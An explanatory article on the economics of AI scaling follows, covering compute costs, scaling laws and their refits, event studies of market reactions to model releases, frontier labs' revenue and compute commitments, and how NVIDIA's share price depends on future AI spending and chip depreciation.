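# Why investors bet on AI scaling, and what market valuations say about AI progress

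## Computing power, share prices and how researchers link them

AI scaling is the practice of making artificial intelligence models more capable by training and running them on more computing power (compute). Evidence for this approach includes scaling laws, which are measured patterns that predict how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, investors have put trillions of dollars into the companies that build such models and the firms that supply their chips, largely because they expect scaling to keep working and be profitable. The price investors will pay for a share or bond depends on their expectations, so economists have tried to infer their beliefs about AI from prices. This requires care because share prices also depend on many things besides AI, and investors who "believe in AI" may believe different things about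 it.

### What compute consists of and who sells it

A deep learning model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. For a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces (tokens), and the output is a prediction of the next token. Training starts from random weights. The computer predicts the next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The weights stay fixed when the finished model runs, but each new token still takes about one multiplication and one addition for each weight in use. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each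 token. One token therefore takes about 74 billion operations, and a long answer contains thousands of tokens.

Training a model is a large one-time cost, while the cost of running it grows with use. The Stanford AI Index, as Taboga reports, put the compute for training at about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Developers spend far more than this on experiments and successor models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed its accounts in autumn 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. It had spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this, and estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. About two thirds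 of the spending therefore went to work that brought in no revenue directly, and investors in such a company are mostly funding future models.

Compute physically consists of processors, memory, buildings and electricity. The processors carry out many multiplications at once, and a model's weights have to be stored in fast memory beside them. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than any one processor of its day could hold, so data centers wire many processors together. In the *NVDA Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (February 2026), NVIDIA, the largest AI chip maker, told analysts that customers were using nearly nine gigawatts of infrastructure built on its Blackwell generation of chips, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

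AI labs get their money from users and investors. Many businesses pay by the token, while individuals can pay a monthly subscription. Nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the frontier labs, the handful of companies that train the most capable models. Labs get much of their compute from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. They also rent from neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them out. For the cloud companies, chips and data centers are capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets that they have to earn back over years.

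Much of that spending goes to NVIDIA. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. According to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data center sales, and a mixed group of AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises for $47.5 billion. It is harder to establish who ultimately uses the chips, because many go first to companies that assemble servers. NVIDIA buys from memory makers and has to order years ahead. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But 'Disciplined'* reported that its commitments for future supply and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of memory.

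Several companies stand at more than one point in this chain. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft also sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. Amazon and Google have their own AI chips, which Anthropic uses alongside chips from NVIDIA and AMD, so an extra dollar of Anthropic's spending does not necessarily go to NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware counts roughly $800 billion in supply deals in the filing. The largest item is about $161 billion in rent to the chip company Broadcom for equipment that runs on Google's design.

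Anthropic also buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, so every large order relies on a forecast of how much it will need. These forecasts can also be too low. In the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher cost than under its long-term contracts, and it gave this as the main reason for its return to an operating loss, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

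### From expected profits to a share price

A share gives its owner a claim on part of whatever the company pays out, through dividends or share buybacks, for as long as the company lasts. Payouts come out of profits, so the price of a share is the value today of expected future profits. Investors require a yearly return for waiting, called the discount rate, because they could put their money elsewhere in the meantime and the future payout may never come. At a discount rate of 9%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $42 now.

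The value of a share is the sum of all its future payouts, each scaled down in this way. If the payout grows at the same rate every year for ever, the terms form a geometric series, and the sum reduces to a short formula that bears the name of the economist Myron Gordon:

value = next year's payout ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The formula holds only while the discount rate exceeds the growth rate; otherwise the sum has no limit. With a discount rate of 9% and growth of 5%, a share that will pay $4 next year is worth 4 ÷ 0.04, or $100. If investors come to expect growth of 6%, the value rises to 4 ÷ 0.03, or $133. The value also rises to $133 if they still expect growth of 5% but accept a return of 8%. Someone who sees only the price rise by a third cannot tell whether investors expect faster growth or accept a lower return.

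Andrews and Farboodi (2025) note in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the price of a risky asset such as a share can change because investors expect different payments or because they discount those payments at a different rate. They therefore study interest rates on government bonds, whose payments are fixed in advance.

Two more properties of the formula matter for companies that people expect to grow fast. First, much of the share price comes from distant payouts. In the $100 example, payouts after the tenth year make up about 69% of the price. Second, the price is very sensitive to the growth forecast. With growth of 8% and a discount rate of 9%, the same share is worth $400, but if investors lower their growth forecast to 7%, it is worth $200. A company's shares can therefore lose half their value while everyone still expects its profits to grow strongly. No company grows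 at one rate forever, especially one like NVIDIA, whose revenue doubled in a year. Analysts usually forecast the early years one by one and apply the formula only to later years, but the value they calculate for those later years is still just as sensitive to the growth forecast.

### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much news released on a known date changed a share's price. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) gives the standard account of the method. The researcher chooses an event window, often the day of the announcement and the day after, and an earlier estimation window, such as the previous 120 trading days. The researcher uses the estimation window to calculate the normal return, which is the return expected without the news, given how the whole market moved. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return,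 and the researcher attributes it to the news.

Suppose a chip maker's shares have moved, on average, 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. On the day a frontier lab releases a new model, the market rises 1% and the chip maker's shares rise 4%. The normal return is 1.5%, so the abnormal return is 2.5%. If the company was worth $1 trillion the evening before, investors apparently valued the news at $25 billion.

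Share prices seem to move even without news. If a share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, a move of at least 2.5 points in either direction happens by chance on about one day in five. A move of that size after a single release is therefore weak evidence that the release caused it. Over 25 separate releases, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.4 points, and an average of 2.5 points would be very hard to attribute to chance.

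Leaks also distort the measurement. If testers had the model a week early and word spread, the shares might already have made an abnormal gain of 2% by the eve of the release. If the release day then adds 0.5%, a researcher who looks only at that day misses four fifths of the effect. Investors can also anticipate the result without a leak. If the chip maker's share would be worth $110 if the model succeeds and $100 if it fails, and investors think success is 80% likely, the share already trades at $108. Success then raises the price by less than 2%, while failure lowers it by more than 7%. Prices respond to the difference between the news and what people expected, so a good model that falls short of the rumors can lower the share price. MacKinlay counts partly anticipated events among the method's less successful applications, and gives the example of new regulations, which politicians debate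 for so long that prices adjust gradually.

Other news on the same day can also distort the result. If the chip maker announced an order that afternoon that alone would have raised its shares 3%, the new model actually lowered them by half a point, and the study's estimate has the wrong sign. Measuring the effect of AI news is also harder where chip makers and cloud companies make up much of the market index. Good news about AI then raises the index too, so adjusting for the market removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for.

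Researchers can detect an event's effect on share prices much more reliably when they know its exact date. MacKinlay calculates that, with 50 companies whose shares are fairly volatile, a test would detect a true abnormal return of 1% in 94% of cases using daily prices, 35% using weekly prices and 12% using monthly ones. The day on which an AI release affects prices is seldom so clear. Andrews and Farboodi find that bond yields seem to start moving before the release dates, and point out that outside experts had early access to at least some of the models. Share prices reacted late to DeepSeek R1, which was released on January 20, 2025. They moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after data on its adoption and outside analyses had circulated.

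A wider window captures more of the market's reaction to a release, but also more unrelated news. Taboga's window for Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, included company earnings reports, a general fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so he presents his figures as descriptive and makes no claim about causes. Andrews and Farboodi address the problem by pooling 30 release dates, so that unrelated news should largely cancel out unless it tends to fall on the same days as model releases.

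### Four beliefs about AI

Even a clean abnormal return leaves open which belief has changed. Talk of "confidence in AI" commonly runs together four:

1. AI models will become more capable.
2. People and businesses will pay for them.
3. Meeting that demand will take more chips.
4. A given company will keep the profit.

A better model may still not sell at a price that covers its cost, especially if a competitor gives away something nearly as good, as can happen with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Revenue can also grow at a different rate from the computing power used to earn it. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its cost of serving customers was only about 2.3 times as high, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. Some of that gap reflects efficiency, and some probably reflects a shortage, since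 the company says that demand exceeded the compute it could get.

Share prices reacted differently to the two Chinese releases. DeepSeek R1 came with claims of very low training costs, and Taboga argues that investors took it as news about how many chips AI would need. NVIDIA's shares fell 17.0% after the release of a more capable model, even though the company's fortunes depend on AI. Kimi K3 was also close to the best models of its time, but its prices were close to theirs too, and it gave no comparable reason to expect AI to need fewer chips. NVIDIA fell 4.6%, while two rival Chinese labs, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga reads this as news about competition, and so about who would keep the profit. This reading is plausible but unproven, because there was so much other news in both windows. Still, it is hard to explain both patterns by a general rise or fall in investors'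 belief in AI.

How profit is divided among companies can also change while chip sales keep rising. NVIDIA kept 74.8% of its revenue after direct product costs in the autumn quarter of 2026. For the following quarter, it forecast higher revenue of $130 billion but a lower margin of 71% to 72%, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*.

Economists look for beliefs about AI in several kinds of prices, which depend on different items in the list. A chip maker's share price depends most directly on demand for chips and on how much of the proceeds the company can keep. When a new model comes out, the pattern of gains and losses across many listed companies can help researchers separate the effects of demand for chips from those of competition among labs. A private funding round values a single lab, so its price depends on how much the lab's customers will pay and how much of the profit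 the lab can keep. Government bonds pay the same whichever company wins. Economists study real interest rates on these bonds for signs that investors expect AI capable enough to change living standards or threaten human survival.

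## Why investors expect more computing power to pay

The case for spending on compute rests on a loop in which compute produces better models, better models attract paying users, and their payments buy more compute. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), described the company's business this way in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, and added that "the cycle compounds". Any step can fail even if the others hold. Researchers have measured the first step, from compute to lower error, far more closely than the rest.

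### How error falls as compute grows

The error in a scaling law is the model's loss. Researchers calculate it on text the model has not trained on, by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A model that gives the right token a probability of 14% every time has a loss of about 1.97.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law, in which multiplying the compute by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Their exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). They saw no flattening at the upper end of the trend, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.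 Four of the ten authors (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) are among the seven founders of Anthropic that Mint lists from the company's 2026 share prospectus.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a lab with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

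loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from using too small a model, and the third is the error from training on too little text. Together these two terms are the reducible error.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C of roughly 6ND. For a fixed C, a lab can only raise N by lowering D. The best split is where shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. There, N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both reducible terms in the loss formula then shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

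The published exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give a combined exponent of −0.154. Ten times the compute, optimally allocated, therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30% (10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70). The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised labs to use most new compute for larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement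 mainly to how the earlier team had set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traces the disagreement instead to other training settings, including a warm-up phase that was too long for small models.

The correction was worth a lot of money. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new split cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for the largest models of 2022. For the largest models, a lab could gain as much from the new split as from a data center four times the size.

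### How far the numbers can stretch

The original fit contained a mistake. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors and positions of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The new fit has exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 and a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. One of the original authors confirmed that the mistake occurred because the fitting program had stopped too early. With the new exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 34%, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute instead of 90.

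The refit also resolved a contradiction between the published formula, which implied that the best model would train on about 70 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla itself, which was trained on 20. The refitted formula is consistent with 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that this ratio barely changes even if the original parameter counts were off by as much as 15%.

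Under the refitted formula, Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. A model trained with ten times the compute would have a loss of about 1.92, which is less than 3% lower, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that small exponents turn large increases in compute into modest reductions in loss, and treats the scaling law as a description of the range in which researchers measured it.

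Investors need forecasts beyond that range. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard formula to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other parameter values that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended all these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of how much compute a given loss would require differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Imperfect fitting explained only part of this spread. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. If one such curve implied that reaching a target would cost $1 billion, another that fit about as well could imply a cost of $75 billion.

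The formula also leaves out the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models on far more text than this ratio prescribes, accepting a less efficient training run because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### From lower error to useful skills

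Customers pay for working software or a correct contract, and the loss doesn't measure either. One reason to expect a connection between the loss and what customers pay for is that small errors compound over long tasks. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes 11% of such tasks. At 95% it finishes 60%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Modest, steady gains in accuracy can therefore suddenly turn a useless product into a useful one.

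Chinchilla gives direct evidence that a lower loss can bring better test results. It used the same compute as Gopher, reached a lower loss, and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that it had closely predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

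Loss is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities because it is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower it by predicting names and common phrases better while its reasoning stays the same. OpenAI left its hardest programming problems out of that prediction and said some abilities were still hard to forecast. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. An investor who knows what the next model's loss will be still has to guess what people will be able to do with it.

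### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2024, "scaling" mostly meant using more compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Two other uses of compute have since become central. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. The second comes after training, when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or makes several attempts and picks one.

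OpenAI's o1 model, announced in September 2024, combined reinforcement learning with thinking before answering. Its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition for US high school students rose steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the compute for either one. DeepSeek published a cleaner measurement in January 2025. Reinforcement learning alone raised its R1-Zero model's score on the same competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, and taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

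These gains have diminishing returns too. When OpenAI tested a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, in December 2024, the model scored 75.7% on one setting and 87.5% on another that used 172 times the compute. In October 2025, a team led by researchers at Meta reported on reinforcement learning experiments that took more than 400,000 processor-hours. As compute increased, performance followed an S-shaped curve that leveled off at a ceiling, which a better training method could raise.

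A measurement from July 2026 separates the effect of compute from that of method even more clearly. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after engineers changed how the surrounding software stored the model's earlier reasoning. The model itself was unchanged, and it used one-sixth as many output tokens.

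Longer reasoning shifts more of the spending to the time when customers are using the model, and customers who pay by the token cover the cost of the extra reasoning. That makes the spending less risky for investors, but it also means that a saving like the one in July reduces the number of chips each task needs. Chip sales then grow only if customers bring enough new work.

### From skills to revenue

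OpenAI's own figures are the simplest evidence that better models and more compute bring in money. Friar reports that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute and annualized revenue of $2 billion in 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024, and about 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion in 2025. Revenue was close to $10 billion per gigawatt each year. She believes more compute would have brought in customers faster.

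Three yearly figures cannot establish that more compute raises sales. Any two quantities that triple every year keep the same ratio, whether or not one affects the other, and OpenAI bought its compute because it expected customers. The ratio did not stay constant at Anthropic, where spending on compute fell from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. A rise in sales after the release of a new model would be better evidence. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors this happens, and that it needs continual releases to stay competitive.

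The doubts are mostly about customers outside the technology industry. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), says AI has brought them no financial payoff. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* examines the customer stories that Anthropic chose for its own prospectus for evidence of a payoff. Salesforce reported that its developers' output rose 151% in a year. The gains were smaller at PayPal, where sales staff saved 45 minutes a week each, and at the International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, where workers saved about an hour and a half. The article concludes that Claude is impressive in a few fields but of limited use to office workers in general.

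That reading may understate the value and overstate the revenue. If an hour of a salesperson's time is worth $100, saving 45 minutes a week is worth $325 a month. Accenture, a consulting firm that sells Claude projects with Anthropic, caps its own routine spending on Claude at $29 a month per employee. Customers may be getting much more value than they pay for, and that extra value does little to repay the cost of a data center. Competition also keeps prices down. The technology journalist Casey Newton, on NPR's *Anthropic is preparing to go public. A look at the company's plan* (2026), attributed Anthropic's high margins to the company having arguably the best model for most of the previous year or two, while its rivals' models kept improving.

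### From revenue to the next purchase

If the next generation of models needs ten times the compute and chips do not get much cheaper, revenue has to rise almost tenfold to cover the cost. Anthropic's revenue did grow about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to figures from Amodei, its chief executive, in The Decoder.

Labs order compute so far ahead that a wrong revenue forecast can ruin them. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's calculation for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at around $10 billion a year. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion after two years, so in theory Anthropic could order about $1 trillion of compute. But if revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the cost of that order. Amodei said he could not buy on that scale, because the company would go bankrupt if his forecast was off by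 a single year. He instead accepted the risk of having too little compute for his customers.

A technical breakthrough does not remove this problem. Amodei expects AI to become extremely capable soon, but still thinks the revenue could take years to follow. A lab that is right about the technology can still go bankrupt if revenue arrives later than it planned for.

### Spending under uncertainty

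Investors do not need to be confident in every step to put money in, partly because they can stop if early results are poor. Suppose a company can build a first site for $10 billion and learn from it whether demand is strong, which has a 30% chance of being true. A further $100 billion of construction would be worth $150 billion with strong demand, but only $40 billion with weak demand. Committing to everything at once loses $37 billion on average. Building the first site and continuing only if demand is strong gains $5 billion on average, even if the first site earns nothing.

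Friar describes OpenAI's spending this way. She wrote in January 2026 that the company commits capital in stages as it sees demand, and added in July that technical and commercial milestones help decide which projects go ahead. The option is worth much less once a lab has signed long contracts. Anthropic owes more than $475 billion for computing capacity over seven to ten years, and Mint reports that it cannot cancel most of these deals, however little it uses. One large exception is a $120.5 billion deal with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. This means the supplier can also take the chips away when they are scarce.

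Large cloud companies spend for a more defensive reason. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because the company could find other uses for the equipment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk.

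This reasoning can be sound for a company with a lot to lose. If falling behind in AI carries a 10% chance of destroying a business worth $3 trillion, the expected loss is $300 billion, and spending $200 billion to prevent it makes sense even if the data centers never earn a profit. But rivals can reason the same way. If they all spend $200 billion, none gains an advantage, and a fund that owns shares in all of them has paid for each company to protect itself against the others. Heavy spending by hyperscalers is therefore weaker evidence of expected profit than it looks.

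AI labs have another reason to race, which is that a small lead could grow by itself once AI does the research that produces better AI, and coming second might then be worth very little. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop" in this way as the core of Anthropic's plan. On this reading, the company warned investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so.

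The last reason is that the potential market is so large that even a small chance of success can justify a large investment. Anthropic told investors that knowledge workers' output "represented more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025". That is about a third of world economic output that year, which was $118 trillion according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue equal to 1% of the $40 trillion would be $400 billion a year.

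The $40 trillion is the value of work that people now do, not the amount AI companies could charge for it. Anthropic described its near-term opportunity as making these workers more productive. The venture investor Alex Brunicki went further in Fortune (2026) in August, saying one could argue that where a model does a job from start to finish, its market is the whole labor market for that work. Even then, prices would probably fall. If AI did all $40 trillion of the work for a tenth of what it costs now, sellers would take in $4 trillion, and competition among them would determine how much of that was profit.

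### The case against scaling

The oldest objection comes from the scaling laws. Each further cut in error costs several times more than the last, so spending on larger models must eventually stop paying off. In November 2024, several news reports suggested that this point had arrived. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees found it no more reliable at certain tasks such as coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own lab, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. A likely cause was a shortage of new, high-quality text, since the scaling laws assume that the amount of training text grows with the model.

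Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that month that "there is no wall". Both sides were partly right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at 15 to 30 times the price per token of its standard model, and announced within two months that it would withdraw it from its service for developers. By then, progress was coming from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and o3, which relied on both, was well ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics and programming. Investors who had bet specifically on ever larger pretraining runs had the mechanism wrong, and did worse than those who had bet that labs would find some profitable use for more chips.

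Sutskever widened his argument in November 2025. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, in which labs could turn money into better models by following a known recipe, and said that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". His main evidence was that models did very well on difficult exams but repeated simple mistakes in ordinary work, which he took to mean that they generalize much worse than people. He doubted that a hundred times more compute would fix this. Companies would need new ideas, and having more chips than a rival would be less of an advantage.

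The models kept improving after that. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the technology had advanced about as fast as he had expected three years earlier, give or take a year or two. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reported that by September an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to settle for about 90 years. This is strong evidence that AI had not reached a plateau. It is less clear how much of the progress came from scale and how much from research, because the labs were increasing both.

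Ideas and compute are also becoming harder to separate. Testing new ideas takes compute, and most of Anthropic's compute already goes to research and training. AI agents now do some of the research too. In August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of their own, and GPT-5.6 Sol had already helped rewrite the software that serves OpenAI's models, cutting the cost of serving them by 20%. Even if Sutskever is right that ideas are now the scarce resource, a lab still has a reason to order more chips if compute helps it find ideas.

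## What a chip maker's share price assumes about future AI spending

NVIDIA's share price depends on how much compute labs and cloud companies will want several years from now. An outsider can estimate NVIDIA's profit from a lab's plans, then work backward from the current share price to the future profit that would justify it.

### From a lab's plans to NVIDIA's profit

A lab that expects its next models to sell well contracts for computing capacity, usually with a cloud company, which builds data centers and orders chips to fill them. NVIDIA supplies the chips, and its profit is what remains of the price after costs and taxes. Investors price its shares on that profit and on the profits they expect later. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, summarized this as "compute is revenue" when the company reported its results in August 2026.

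In the quarter that ended in October 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It kept about 56 cents of each dollar of sales as profit. Hyperscalers were buying from it at a pace of $240 billion a year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $755 billion, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts. NVIDIA may count a slightly different group of companies as hyperscalers, but on these figures it receives roughly a third of their capital expenditure.

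An extra $100 of capital expenditure would then bring NVIDIA about $32 of revenue and $18 of profit. In early December 2026, NVIDIA's market value (its share price multiplied by the number of shares) was about 13 times its annualized profit from the latest quarter. At that multiple, if investors expected the extra $100 to recur every year, it would add about $230 to NVIDIA's market value.

Labs have already put much of the future spending under contract. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. According to Hindustan Times (2026), OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Its annualized revenue in November was $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. Spread over four years, OpenAI's commitments come to almost $190 billion a year, nearly four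 times that revenue.

Only part of this money will reach NVIDIA. The contracts also cover buildings, electricity, rival chips and the cloud companies' profit, and a lab whose sales disappoint may be unable to pay. The portfolio manager Jonathan Cofsky, quoted in Mint (2026), says investors watch the labs' quarterly revenue closely because labs account for a significant share of the longer-term commitments.

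NVIDIA is also betting heavily on these orders. It has promised its suppliers $390 billion, including $203 billion in its fiscal year 2028, which begins in late January 2027. It expects direct product costs to take 27% to 28% of revenue that year. If the $203 billion covered all of those costs, it would support about $740 billion of sales, 60% above the latest quarter's annualized pace. That fits NVIDIA's forecast of about 75% revenue growth that year.

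### Why chip sales swing more than compute does

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute is 100 units, and 20 of them wear out each year. Customers who want the stock to grow by 50% have to replace 20 units and add 50, so they buy 70. If they want only 20% growth, they replace 20 and add 20, so they buy 40. The chip maker's sales are 43% lower in the second case, even though the stock of compute still grows. Economists call this the accelerator effect.

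The 43% is a shortfall against investors' expectations, and share prices respond to such shortfalls. Sales can fall much less from one year to the next. If customers buy 70 units in the first year, their installed stock reaches 150. In the second year they buy 30 units to replace those that wear out and another 30 to expand the stock by 20%, so sales fall from 70 to 60. Investors who had counted on the stock growing by 50% again were expecting sales of 105.

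Actual spending is now large enough for this to matter. Wachter and Wachter start from a stock of AI equipment worth $620 billion before the boom, assume that a quarter of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and estimate that the five companies will spend $1,090 billion in 2027. Adding each year's spending and subtracting these losses gives a stock of about $2,160 billion at the end of 2027. Replacement in 2028 would cost $540 billion. If customers wanted no growth in the stock that year, spending would halve. It would stay at $1,090 billion only if they wanted the stock to grow by 25%. Buildings last longer than chips, so replacement would probably cost less than this, which makes spending depend even more on growth.

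As chips improve, customers can expand their computing power quickly while their spending on chips grows slowly. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, for example, 70 units cost as much as 54 did a year earlier.

NVIDIA's profit could also fall by a larger percentage than its sales, because of its promises to suppliers. Suppose sales in fiscal 2028 came to $420 billion instead of $740 billion, again 43% less. If NVIDIA still had to pay the full $203 billion and could not use the unused parts later, its profit before overheads would fall 60%, from $537 billion to $217 billion. Investors who had been paying 15 times profit might then pay only 12 times, since they would expect less growth, and the company would lose about two thirds of its value. In practice NVIDIA could use some of the parts in later years, so this is close to a worst case for a slowdown of that size.

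### How long chips last

The number of chips that customers must replace each year is in dispute. A company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it, and counts each year's share as an expense called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming a longer life raises reported profit, though the company has paid the same cash.

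Hyperscalers commonly assumed their servers would last three or four years, and now assume five or six. In late 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused them of understating depreciation and put the total at about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the accusation of misreporting unconvincing. Critics point out that in early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half. Meta's change added $2.6 billion to its 2025 profit of $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. Cooper replies that two companies can plan to replace the same machine at different times, and that the one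 replacing it early can recover some of the cost by selling the old machine. A company that assumes too long a life also has to report higher expenses or a loss later. Amazon recorded about $920 million of such charges on equipment it retired early.

Chips can run for longer than companies assume in their accounts. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch. At one US supercomputing center, operators replaced less than 1% of their A100 and H100 chips per year. Zeoli argues that a chip's assumed life matters less than when it earns income, because it earns most of its money while it is new.

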